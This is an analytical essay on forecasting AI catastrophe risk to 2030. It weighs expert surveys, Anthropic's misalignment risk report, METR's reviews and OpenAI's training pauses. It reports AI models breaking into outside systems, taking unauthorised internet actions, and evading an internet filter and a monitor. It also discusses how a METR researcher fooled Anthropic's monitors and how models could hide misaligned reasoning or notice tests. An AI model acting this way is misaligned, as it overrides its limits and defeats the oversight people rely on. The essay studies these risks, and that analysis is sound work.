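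Recent evidence favours the faster side, since METR's central estimate is well above Greenblatt's range, but it is not conclusive. METR's lower figure of 1.3 is at the top of that range. Todd's date depends on a few months of ratings by Anthropic's own models, and the share of tasks AI does can rise quickly while people still do the hardest and most important ones.

If Clark is right, models could do AI research without people in at least two years of the window, 2029 and 2030. Most of the risk would fall in those years and come from models that other models had largely designed, so today's incidents would be a poor guide to it. If the slow view is right, people will still direct the research in 2030, and the models will be stronger versions of the current ones. The evidence on reckless agents, novices and stolen weights would then apply much better, and a hazard rate that doubles or triples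 each year would be easier to defend than one that rises ninefold.

A forecaster who is unsure which view is right should calculate the risk under each and average the results, not average the growth rates first. Suppose she gives the ninefold row a 20% chance and the tripling row 80%, weights invented for illustration. The average risk is 0.2 × 8.1% + 0.8 × 0.4%, or about 1.9%. Averaging the growth factors first would give 4.2 and a four-year risk of just under 1%. Five sixths of the 1.9% comes from the view she considers unlikely, so she should spend most of her effort deciding whether 20% is the right weight for it.

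## What forecasters and experts have estimated

The Forecasting Research Institute has asked a standing panel of experts to estimate the probability of an AI-related global catastrophe under slow and rapid AI progress. In Wave 9 of the survey, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, slow progress meant that AI would be only a capable assistant to human workers. Rapid progress meant that by 2030 it could match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. The table gives the median estimate for each scenario.

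| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Ratio | 12.5 | 5 | 5 |

According to the institute's summary, rapid progress raises the estimates roughly fivefold. This fits 2050 and 2100, but the figures for 2030 differ by a factor of more than twelve. Multiplying 0.08% by five gives 0.4%, less than half of what the experts gave. The ratio probably falls over time because the scenarios describe progress only up to 2030, and if AI has progressed slowly until then, it still has 20 years to catch up before 2050.

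Both figures for 2030 are conditional, so a forecaster has to decide how likely each scenario is. As an illustration, if rapid progress had a 20% chance and slow progress 80%, with nothing in between, the overall estimate would be 0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 0.08%, or about 0.26%. About three quarters of that comes from the rapid scenario. The panel seems to have expected progress closer to the slow scenario. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 2025 the median expert thought AI would assist in 18% of US work hours by 2030.

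The LEAP panel has 339 experts from industry, academia and policy. The 277 who answered an early survey, reported in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), were 97 think-tank researchers, 63 computer scientists, 60 economists and 57 people from industry. More than half of them were economists or policy researchers, who are better placed to judge how institutions would respond to a disaster than whether a model has hidden aims.

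The same experts think a much smaller disaster is fairly likely. Their median probability of a major harm event by 2050 was 62%, compared with 70% for superforecasters and 35% for the general public. They gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about 15% by 2031, though this is only a rough figure because the product of two medians may not match any expert's actual view. The experts' estimates imply that, even under rapid progress, a major harm event is about 15 times as likely as a global catastrophe over the next few years.

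### A survey with much higher figures

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) at MIT and the University of Queensland surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 and got far more alarming estimates. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. Over three rounds, the experts divided their probabilities for 24 kinds of AI risk from 2025 to 2030 among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic.

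The experts gave 18 of the 24 AI risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome if governments and companies took no new precautions. The highest figures were 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities and 21% for weapons and cyberattacks. The experts estimated that cost-effective precautions would roughly halve both figures but leave every risk at 5% or more.

The 21.5% estimate is more than 20 times the institute's 1% for rapid progress and more than 250 times its 0.08% for slow progress. Much of the gap comes from different definitions of a catastrophe. The Delphi study counted any event that caused at least a million deaths, at least $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy. The institute's "major harm event" has the same dollar threshold, and its panel's implied probability of about 15% by 2031 is well within the range of the Delphi answers.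 The two definitions match only loosely, because the institute also counts any event that kills 50 people and doesn't count damage to democracy. Still, the two groups of experts may disagree much less than their headline figures suggest.

News coverage made the gap look wider. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* reported a one-in-five chance of dangerous weapons capabilities or "mass harm that could kill millions", but an expert who answered 20% could have been thinking of a cyberattack that cost $100 billion and killed nobody. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the experts may have had different kinds of harm in mind, and that the thresholds may not be equally severe. They suggest that a permanent authoritarian regime might be comparable in severity to 100 million deaths rather than one million.

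The choice of experts may also have raised the figures, because each person estimated only the risks in their own field, and people who spend their careers on a danger tend to think it is large. The evidence for this is mixed, however. The people who knew about overreliance on AI ranked it only twentieth for severity, but it came eighth when all the experts picked their three greatest concerns from the full list.

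The method probably pushed the figures up further in two ways. First, Saeri and colleagues reported means, while the institute reports medians. If nine experts said 1% and a tenth said 90%, for example, the median would be 1% but the mean would be 9.9%. Second, experts divided their probability among five levels of harm. An expert who had no idea what would happen might put 20% on each level, and even a fairly confident one might leave a few percent on the worst, just in case. This could explain why none of the 24 risks fell below 5%. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as a summary of what experts believe, not as calibrated frequencies.

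The 24 figures also cannot be combined into a total. The University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026) describes the result as at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. That is a safe lower bound, but the experts never estimated the chance that at least one of the risks would turn catastrophic. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance, the total would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. If the risks were all different names for the same few disasters, the total would be close to the largest single figure, 21.5%. The study is useful for estimating the chance of a major harm event and for comparing risks, but it gives hardly any information about the chance that AI kills 800 million people.

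### The 2022 tournament

The best-known very low estimates come from the institute's earlier Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It brought together 169 experts and superforecasters from June to October 2022, ending a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Participants forecast in teams, wrote out their reasons and could win money by persuading others. The median superforecaster estimated a 0.01% chance that an AI catastrophe would kill more than 10% of humanity by 2030, and the median domain expert estimated 0.35%.

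The groups disagreed less about the long run. Superforecasters gave such a catastrophe a 2.1% chance by 2100 and AI experts gave it 12%, according to Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?*. The experts' figure was 35 times the superforecasters' for 2030 but less than six times for 2100. Superforecasters put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and experts put it at 3%.

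The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few participants changed their minds, even though they could earn money by persuading each other. Participants who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. This suggests that part of the disagreement was about how fragile the world is and had little to do with AI.

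Recruitment probably widened the gap. Commenters on the announcement pointed out that about 42% of the experts, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as a leading threat to humanity. About half of the experts also dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, and the experts who stayed may have been unusually worried.

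The newer panel includes experts from a wider range of fields, and the earlier tendency for experts to be more worried than superforecasters has weakened. In Wave 9, the superforecasters gave the major harm event a higher probability than the experts did.

### Why the two sides disagree

The institute followed up in April and May 2023 by bringing together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were not. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The concerned participants were all domain experts, whom the institute found through the study's funder and the effective altruism community. Both groups spent eight weeks on background reading, written debate and video calls, and the median sceptic put in 80 hours.

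In a Forecasting Research Institute exercise, 22 informed people estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The median estimate among concerned participants fell from 25% at the start to 20% at the end, while the median among sceptics rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. The organisers chose people because they disagreed, so neither group's median represents experts or superforecasters in general. The exercise is useful for what the institute learned about why the participants could not agree.

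The institute found moderate evidence that misunderstanding did not explain the disagreement, because each side could summarise the other's arguments well. Another possible explanation was that the two sides expected different things to happen before 2030, in which case events would soon show who was right. But when the participants searched for questions whose answers would change their minds, they expected one of the best to close only about 5% of the gap between the two sides.

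Much of the disagreement was about timing. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform humans at the mental work in nearly all parts of the economy by 2100. Over the next thousand years, the median sceptic gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low wellbeing, not far below the concerned group's 40%. But the concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics did not expect this until 2450.

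The sceptics mostly predicted that the danger from AI would come late, rather than that AI would turn out to be safe. Many of them considered their own risk figures worryingly high. The timing matters a great deal here because this forecast ends in 2030.

The groups also reasoned differently. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many steps, while the concerned group was more willing to rely on them. For both sides, one of the most informative questions was whether their own peers would change their minds, which suggests that some of these probabilities depend on the views of the people around the forecaster.

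One of the cruxes was whether METR or a similar body would conclude by 2030 that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The sceptics gave this about a 1% chance, but said such a finding would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, discussed this crux in the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024).

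These figures imply that the sceptics' risk from futures in which such a finding appeared by 2030 was only 1% × 1%, or 0.01%. That is a tenth of their total, so they expected nine tenths of the risk to come without this early warning. Its absence in the next few years should therefore do little to reassure them. Such a finding would be a strong reason to revise a low forecast upwards. It is unclear whether the Hugging Face attack counts as one, because it did not show whether the agents would have resisted a shutdown.

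### Samotsvety's estimates

Other forecasters with good records have given higher figures. In October 2024, Samotsvety, a small forecasting group, estimated the chance that each of several causes would kill more than a million people in at least one of the next ten years. It gave AI about 10%, compared with 23% for war, 22% for natural pandemics and 2.2% for biological weapons. These categories overlap, so a biological weapon that AI invented and an army used in a world war would count under AI, biological weapons and war.

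Six forecasters contributed to the AI figure, answering 1%, 2%, 10%, 16%, 35% and 40%. Samotsvety combined these by taking the geometric mean of the odds, which gives 9.7%. The median would have been 13% and the ordinary average about 17%. The choice of formula can nearly double the result because there were so few forecasters and their answers varied so widely.

The forecasters' notes show where the spread comes from. One of them gave superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, a 40% chance of arriving within ten years. She or he put the chance of a million deaths at 70% if it arrived and 20% if it did not:

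0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.4

One forecaster's estimate included wars fought with AI, which many definitions of an AI catastrophe would exclude. Another forecaster's estimate varied a hundredfold, from 0.2% to 20%.

A third cited the prediction platform Metaculus, whose users at the time gave AI a 5% chance of killing a tenth of humanity by 2100, and a 50% chance that such a catastrophe, if it happened, would come by 2035. Together these imply about a 2.5% chance by 2035. This figure is more relevant to a global catastrophe than Samotsvety's 10%, which used a threshold of a million deaths, 1/800 of the 800 million people in a tenth of humanity. It is also far higher than the estimate the tournament's superforecasters had given two years earlier, although it covers five more years.

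### How their forecasts of AI progress turned out

By 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute could check 38 of the tournament's 172 questions against what had happened. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and domain experts had both badly underestimated AI progress. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across that result and three other benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

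These results are poor, but they are more like one large mistake than four separate ones, because anyone who underestimated the general pace of AI in 2022 was bound to get all four questions wrong.

Forecasters may still be underestimating the pace of AI progress. In Wave 8 of its survey, from April to May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how long METR's time horizon would be by the end of the year, based on tasks that a model completes 80% of the time rather than half. The record when the survey opened was 1.5 hours, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) notes that METR measured an early Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed. Most of the progress that the median expert expected by the end of the year had appeared in under three weeks.

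The panel ranked AI's importance in 2040 against past technologies on a ten-point scale. Experts who answered in both 2025 and 2026 raised their rankings by 0.2 points, and the superforecasters raised theirs by 0.39. The superforecasters' most common answer changed from a technology of the decade, like credit cards, in 2025 to a technology of the century, like electricity, in 2026.

Over all 38 questions in the tournament, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and the institute found no significant correlation between a person's accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk. The results therefore give only limited support to the conclusion that people who underestimated AI also underestimated the risk of catastrophe, or that the experts, who were less wrong about AI, deserve more trust about the danger.

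The tournament's results are weak evidence in both directions, because most of the questions had nothing to do with AI, and many concerned unlikely events or things that change slowly. Individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that predicted no change. One commenter on the tournament named Samotsvety and Metaculus as forecasters with outstanding results elsewhere. Both estimate higher AI risks than the average superforecaster, but two examples are too few to establish a pattern, as the commenter acknowledged.

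Forecasters have also overestimated some kinds of progress. In the tournament, they expected far too much progress in green hydrogen and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air. Those who predicted the results of the laboratory trial with novices overestimated how much AI would help people do physical work, even though similar forecasters had underestimated how well it would do on written tests. A catastrophe requires physical events, so underestimating AI's benchmark results does not mean forecasters have underestimated the risk of catastrophe to the same degree.

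Forecasters' conditional answers suggest how large a correction to make. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 0.225%, or at 1% if cheap AI could fully replace human labour by 2070, which is about 4.4 times as high. In Wave 9, assuming rapid progress multiplied the experts' estimate of the risk for 2030 by 12.5. Multiplying the superforecasters' 0.01% for 2030 by these factors gives about 0.04% to 0.13%.

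By this reasoning, the original 0.01% is probably several times too low, but being wrong about the pace of AI does not by itself justify an estimate of several percent. To justify that estimate, a forecaster would also have to think that these groups underestimate how dangerous very capable AI would be once it existed, and the Olympiad result is not evidence about that.

### The case for a very low figure

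People who give very low figures point first to how rarely any event kills on such a scale. Samotsvety's forecasters put the death toll of the two world wars at between 10 million and 100 million. Even the top of that range is only about a twentieth of the people then alive. Nothing in modern history has killed a tenth of humanity within five years. AI has killed almost no one so far and would have to reach that toll soon.

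They also think the killing itself would be very hard. People live all over the world, many in remote places, and would do everything they could to survive. Armies and governments would fight back. Several teams in the tournament gave this as a reason for low estimates of extinction risk, and some applied it to the 10% threshold too. In Wave 9, forecasters who doubted that a catastrophe would reach that threshold expected smaller disasters to lead governments to impose protections first.

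The sceptics' distrust of long arguments also has something behind it. Elaborate predictions of how the future will go are usually wrong. One commenter on the 2023 study went further, arguing that if an argument cannot move people with good records of prediction after weeks of discussion, it is unlikely to be good enough. (The sceptics did move, from 0.1% to 0.12%.)

All these considerations are strongest over a short period, because governments and infrastructure will not be completely different by 2030 and a model with hostile aims would have little time to gain control of what it needed. Their weak point is the assumption that the world changes slowly. The people who relied on that assumption about AI have already been badly wrong. Warnings also help only if somebody acts on them, and OpenAI did not act on the early signs before the Hugging Face attack.

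### The case for more than 10%

People who give high figures start from a different precedent. On most continents, many large mammals died out after humans arrived. Humans were more intelligent and did not need to hate the mammals to exterminate them. They argue that once AI is much more capable than people, anyone who expects people to stay in control has to show why.

In the 2023 study, the concerned group began its summary of its position with the claim that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right, some of which seem unlikely. This reverses the sceptics' objection that catastrophe requires a long chain of events. To take an invented example, if survival depended on five independent things, each with a 90% chance of going right, the chance that all five went right would be 0.9⁵, or about 59%. Whether multiplying probabilities favours safety or disaster therefore depends on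 which outcome needs the long chain. The group argued that a base rate cannot settle that when the event has no precedent and nobody knows what to compare it with.

Evan Hubinger, the head of Anthropic's alignment science team, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026). He gave the estimate in September 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the company with a public warning. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds* quotes Hubinger's reason: "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

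Hubinger added that current models pose a low risk. He worries about superintelligence that arises when AI improves itself, and Anthropic says this self-improvement is happening faster than it expected. His estimate therefore depends on what developers build over the next few years and whether they learn to control it in time.

The computer scientist Wendy Hall, who advises the United Nations, suggested that such statements could be partly marketing, since Anthropic and OpenAI are both preparing to sell shares to the public. That explanation fits Coxon badly, because he gave up his job and accused both companies of acting irresponsibly. A better reason to treat the statements with caution is that people who believe AI could end the world are more likely to work on preventing it, so a sample of safety researchers will always contain many who are alarmed. These researchers may also know more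 than outsiders about unreleased models, and it is hard to tell how much of their alarm comes from that knowledge and how much from their earlier beliefs.

Most of the high estimates cover a decade or more. The tournament's 12% and the concerned group's 20% run to 2100, and Hubinger's estimate covers a decade. Samuel Marks, another senior Anthropic researcher, warned that extinction or something similarly bad could happen "in the next few years", and Coxon said that people building AI fear it by the end of the decade, but neither gave a probability. The Delphi study's estimates end in 2030, but they concern far smaller events. None of these sources puts the chance of a global catastrophe by 2030 above 10%.

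Converting a longer forecast into a shorter one requires an assumption about how the hazard rate changes. Suppose the risk over ten years is exactly 10%. If the hazard rate is constant, the risk over the first four years is about 4%. If the rate doubles every year, the four-year risk is about 0.15%, and if it triples every year, about 0.014%. These figures are so low because nearly all the danger comes at the end of the decade. A forecaster could therefore accept Hubinger's 10% and still give a figure for the next four years close to the one the superforecasters gave in 2022.

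The assumption that risk grows smoothly may be wrong for someone who mainly fears superintelligence, since the danger would rise sharply when it arrived. If AI does research entirely on its own by the end of 2028, as Jack Clark thinks is likely, a large part of Hubinger's 10% could fall before 2031, but hardly any of it would if that point comes in 2033.

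## What developers say about their own models, and how far to trust it

Evan Hubinger's view that current models pose a low risk is also the official position of his employer, Anthropic, which rated the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models as "low" in its August 2026 risk report. Forecasters have good reason to read the report closely because nobody outside the company has seen as much of the evidence. But Anthropic makes money from the models it was rating, and a rating of "low" doesn't give forecasters a probability.

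The report covers the models Anthropic had on 15 July and addresses misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons separately. The misalignment argument is the most formal of the three, so a reader who disagrees with the rating can find the exact step where she would have chosen a different value.

### Five parts of the risk

Anthropic defines misalignment risk as the total catastrophic harm to expect from its models' misaligned computations after its safeguards have stopped what they can. It adds up five parts:

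total risk = known + unknown pervasive + unknown context-dependent + uncovered pathways + deliberately engineered

The first part covers known misalignment, which Anthropic has already seen in its models. The second and third cover unknown misalignment that is either widespread ("pervasive") or confined to narrow conditions ("context-dependent"). These three parts count only harm that comes through the eight pathways, such as a model copying its weights to an outside computer. The fourth part covers harm through any other route, and the fifth covers misalignment that a person or another model deliberately trains into a model.

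Anthropic treats each of the first three parts as a product of three factors. In simplified notation:

risk = p × h × f

Here p is the probability that the misalignment exists, h is the harm it would do if nothing stopped it, and f is the probability that safeguards fail to stop it. Anthropic rates the factors in words and supports the ratings with eight numbered claims. Most of the other claims depend on claim 1, that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities.

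| Part of the risk | It exists (p) | Harm if nothing stops it (h) | Safeguards fail (f) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, already observed | Low (Claim 2) | Low (Claim 5) |
| Unknown pervasive | Very low (Claim 3) | Not rated | Somewhat low (Claim 6) |
| Unknown context-dependent | Low, combined with h (Claim 4) | Low, combined with p (Claim 4) | Low (Claim 5) |
| Uncovered pathways | Low overall (Claim 7) | | |
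| Deliberately engineered | Low overall (Claim 8) | | |

In the first row, p is at its maximum, so the other two factors have to be small. Anthropic finds the misconduct it has seen concerning but not catastrophic. It thinks the models were only trying to do well at their assigned tasks, and it has seen no sign that they concealed anything worse.

This assessment omitted at least one known case. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test. Anthropic published its risk report ten days later without reviewing the transcripts. Anthropic acknowledges that the institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so a misconfigured test environment cannot explain what happened.

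The pervasive row depends almost entirely on p. Anthropic does not rate the harm, which could be enormous, and claims only that its safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent it. Claim 3 therefore has to show that such misalignment is very unlikely to exist, and Anthropic gives four arguments for it:

- Earlier Claude models, which it trained in similar ways, showed nothing of the kind.
- When its researchers deliberately trained models to be misaligned, the results were easy to notice.
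- Its actual training methods probably did not produce misalignment that stayed invisible until deployment.
- Its alignment tests would probably have found any that existed.

Anthropic considers each argument enough for "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and reaches "very unlikely" by combining them. This would be sound if the arguments could fail separately, but they all assume that a misaligned model would reveal its misalignment. If that assumption is wrong, they could all fail at once. The Hugging Face attack also made Anthropic less confident in the second argument, although the models involved were OpenAI's.

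Anthropic supports Claim 4, which covers context-dependent misalignment, with similar arguments, but they are weaker here because testers are less likely to create the conditions that trigger it. Anthropic adds that current models are not capable enough to get every step of a catastrophic plan right. This argument does not depend on anyone noticing misconduct, but it will no longer hold once models improve enough.

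In Claim 5, Anthropic expects that for most reversible harm, a misbehaving model would try repeatedly, monitors would see many of the attempts and catch at least one, and staff would fix the problem. To use invented numbers, if monitors covered half of a model's activity and caught a fifth of the attempts they covered, they would miss a single attempt 90% of the time but miss all of 20 attempts only about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). This assumes that each attempt has an independent chance of detection, which is false if the monitors consistently miss the same kind of attempt.

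Repetition doesn't help against a model that has to succeed only once, for example in copying its weights to an outside computer. Anthropic therefore argues separately that the company would probably stop irreversible harm.

Anthropic's report gives much less support for its claims about the last two parts of the risk. For Claim 7, Anthropic looked for other pathways and concluded that its eight were sufficient. For Claim 8, it argues that anyone who gave a model a hidden aim would have trouble getting it past the company's monitoring, and that few people would have a motive to cause a catastrophe. The report gives a forecaster who mainly fears a pathway nobody has thought of little reason to be less worried.

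### How much depends on Claim 1

Anthropic uses "covert capabilities" to mean a model's ability to intentionally undermine the oversight that the company uses to evaluate its behaviour and limit the harm. Finding no traces of misalignment is evidence of safety if models lack this ability, because a misaligned model should then leave some, but it means very little if they have it.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a forecaster starts with a 10% probability that a model has severe pervasive misalignment, and its developer then searches for misconduct and finds none. If a misaligned model could not hide and the search had a 99% chance of catching it, the probability falls to about 0.1%. If a misaligned model could hide perfectly, the probability stays at 10%, because the search would have found nothing whether or not the model was misaligned.

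Now suppose she thinks there is a 5% chance that the model could hide. After the empty search, the probability of misalignment is

0.1 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01) / [0.1 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01) + 0.9] ≈ 0.66%

That is about six times the figure for a model that certainly could not hide, and more than four fifths of it comes from the 5% chance that the model could. A search that missed one misaligned model in 1,000, instead of one in 100, would lower the result only to 0.56%. Beyond a certain point, finding out whether models can hide is more useful than searching harder for misconduct.

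The best outside evidence on this comes from the METR researcher who tested Anthropic's monitoring from inside the company. Acting in place of an AI model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But monitors that could also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have caught the plan almost immediately. METR concluded that the monitors would be very hard for current models to defeat, because models do much of their planning in text that monitors can read.

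This supports Claim 1 for now, but a future model that could plan without writing its plans down, or could write misleading ones, would be in the researcher's position and might need only modest effort. Anthropic lists four limitations of its argument. The first is that models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, and another is that capabilities and behaviour might change suddenly with scale.

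Claim 1 also covers only intentional evasion, but Mythos 5 got past a monitor without attempting deception. A forecaster could accept Claim 1 and still expect monitors to miss such misconduct.

Searches can also miss things for ordinary reasons. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three break-ins, but overlooked a set in which models also had internet access. Anthropic found that set in August while gathering material to share with METR, and it contained the fourth break-in. The much wider search that followed is reassuring, but it relied on a Claude model to recognise misconduct by other Claude models in the 9.2 million transcripts flagged by an initial scan.

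### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic's rating of misalignment risk changed slowly until August 2026:

- In October 2025, Bowman and colleagues called the risk from the models of that summer "very low, but not fully negligible".
- In February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk "very low".
- In April, Anthropic rated the risk from Claude Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models", and said it needed to work faster on safeguards to keep the risk low.
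- In August, it raised the rating to "low".

A verbal scale can hide changes in a developer's risk estimate. Anthropic's April rating stayed in the same category even though the company believed the risk had increased.

Anthropic attributed the August change to the recent cybersecurity incidents, as SiliconANGLE reported. The company also said the evidence could still plausibly support "very low", so it apparently regarded the case as borderline.

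The new rating is higher partly because it corrects the February one, so it does not necessarily mean that the models had become more dangerous since then. The earliest break-in happened in January, so when Anthropic published its February report, one of its models had already broken into outside systems without the company knowing. Anthropic also retroactively raised its February rating for known chemical and biological weapons, because of the gap in the contractor platforms' classifiers. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the ratings for these two dangers rose, but neither went above "low".

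Anthropic can only rate risks using the incidents it has found, so a forecaster who uses its newest rating should allow for the chance that Anthropic will revise that rating too.

### What METR's reviews add

METR has reviewed Anthropic's misalignment arguments since the first trial run. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic wanted its conclusion to also apply to future models within a specified scope. If that worked, a developer would not need a new argument for each model, but Anthropic wrote new assessments for Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and for Mythos Preview in April.

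METR received an unredacted version of the Opus 4.6 assessment for review in February and a revised version in March. It agreed that the risk of the model's misaligned actions substantially enabling a catastrophe was "very low but not negligible", but found several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments.

METR disagreed with Anthropic mainly about the alignment assessment, the set of tests meant to reveal misaligned behaviour. It thought the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the results. It also knew of some minor misaligned behaviour that the tests had missed, and suspected there was more. It recommended that Anthropic investigate both test awareness and misaligned reasoning that a model disguises.

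METR added that it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the public had not already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. The model that broke into outside systems in January was an early version of Opus 4.6, but this does not contradict METR's statement because the break-in happened during a test. It shows that a clean public record can reassure even careful reviewers while the company holds evidence of a serious problem that nobody has read.

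The October review, by Jurkovic and colleagues, covered the August report. Mowshowitz, in a heading in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, describes METR as questioning the report's methods while affirming that the risk is low. METR had again accepted Anthropic's conclusion without fully accepting its argument.

METR had only the risk report to work from and calls its October review "relatively lightweight". It agreed to do the review before Anthropic announced greater access for independent evaluators. Anthropic had the right to veto the review and did not use it, but readers can't know whether it would have allowed a review that rated the risk as high. The published review is therefore somewhat weaker evidence than it would be if Anthropic had no veto.

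The terms were better by November. METR had extensive non-public data for its review of the section on automated research. Anthropic could redact that data, but METR could disclose any redactions and whether its findings depended significantly on the missing material, so readers could tell which conclusions they had to take on trust.

These reviews make it less likely that Anthropic overlooked something obvious or misrepresented its evidence. They are less useful for checking Claim 1, because reviewers who read a company's report learn only about the misconduct the company has found.

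### OpenAI's pauses and safety cases

The levels in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework describe only what a model can do. To judge the chance of a catastrophe, a forecaster who reads that GPT-6 Astra is "Critical" for cybersecurity still has to estimate how likely people are to misuse it and how much damage they would do.

An internal group of OpenAI leaders recommends which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI says its leadership can reject these recommendations, with oversight from a board committee. People who answer for the company's commercial results can therefore overrule the group's safety advice.

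In 2026, OpenAI's actions were more informative than its levels. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reported that on 7 August OpenAI had paused parts of Astra's development after internal tests showed significant progress in cybersecurity and autonomous coding. X-Risk Daily also reported that on 18 August OpenAI said it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems. For two weeks it had stopped reinforcement learning aimed at deployment, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

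In September OpenAI went further and paused training of its most advanced models, a decision that Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026) attributes to safety concerns. The August overhaul had evidently not closed every gap, since OpenAI says it paused training after an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access on 20 September and sent questions to an outside chatbot.

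A developer loses time and money when it pauses training, so a pause is stronger evidence of concern than a statement. Its effect on the risk is less clear. A two-week pause covers about 1% of a four-year window, so its direct effect would be tiny even if it removed all risk while it lasted. A pause would reduce risk mainly through what the company fixes before it resumes. A forecaster should also ask why the company had to stop, because the same pause can show both that OpenAI takes danger seriously and that its ordinary controls had failed.

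OpenAI has also begun to use *safety cases*. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define these as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and trace them to safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed them as one way for developers to explain why they think their systems are safe enough, and suggested that they could also inform internal deployment decisions.

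In September 2026, OpenAI set out guidelines on safety cases for training, and in November it described the stages of review that its models go through. Extending safety cases to training matters because the August and September pauses both followed events that happened before release. It is also harder, because there is no finished model to test when training starts. The safety case has to rely on the training environment and the monitoring, and the developer needs to revise it as the model becomes more capable.

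The Hugging Face attack shows how a safety case could help. A safety case for that exercise would have had to include the premise that every agent worked alone and without internet access. Someone could then have asked how OpenAI knew this and what it would do if the premise turned out to be false. Somebody would still have needed to check the premise.

David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI publishes with each major launch, including the one for Astra, resigned in the autumn of 2026. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, Mowshowitz quotes his explanation that AI companies "aren't being nearly careful enough" and need to change their culture as well as their rules. According to Mowshowitz, Robinson is not especially worried about human extinction. Robinson's criticism is therefore weak evidence about the final step to global catastrophe, but fairly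 strong evidence that a company with poor safety habits can produce a well-written safety report.

### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets thresholds called Critical Capability Levels. By late 2025, the company was also publishing reports on how new Gemini models compared with those levels. A forecaster can learn from these reports which dangerous abilities Google tested for and how close a model came to each level.

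Those documents did not include an equivalent of Anthropic's misalignment argument, which covers released and unreleased models together and ends in an overall rating of the risk. Its absence makes Google's risk harder to estimate but does not raise or lower it. A forecaster who compared the two companies by counting their alarming disclosures would penalise Anthropic for disclosing more.

A framework also sets out what a company has committed to do, rather than estimating the risk from its models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed the commitments of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria, many adapted from established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company could score well on such criteria even if its models were dangerous, and badly even if they were too weak to do much harm.

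### The company's interest in the answer

A developer that rated its own risk as high would face questions from regulators, customers and its own staff about why it was still training models. This pressure could affect the rating even if nobody lies. The staff who write the risk report have spent months looking at the company's safeguards, and may read ambiguous evidence more favourably than an outsider would.

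Anthropic's treatment of the break-ins fits this concern. Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company whom Mowshowitz discusses, points to Anthropic's letter telling Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration". Anthropic later backed away from that position. It also raised its February ratings for misalignment and for known chemical and biological weapons. All three corrections were towards more risk. If corrections were equally likely to go either way, all three would go towards more risk one time in eight, so the pattern is suggestive but not strong evidence of bias.

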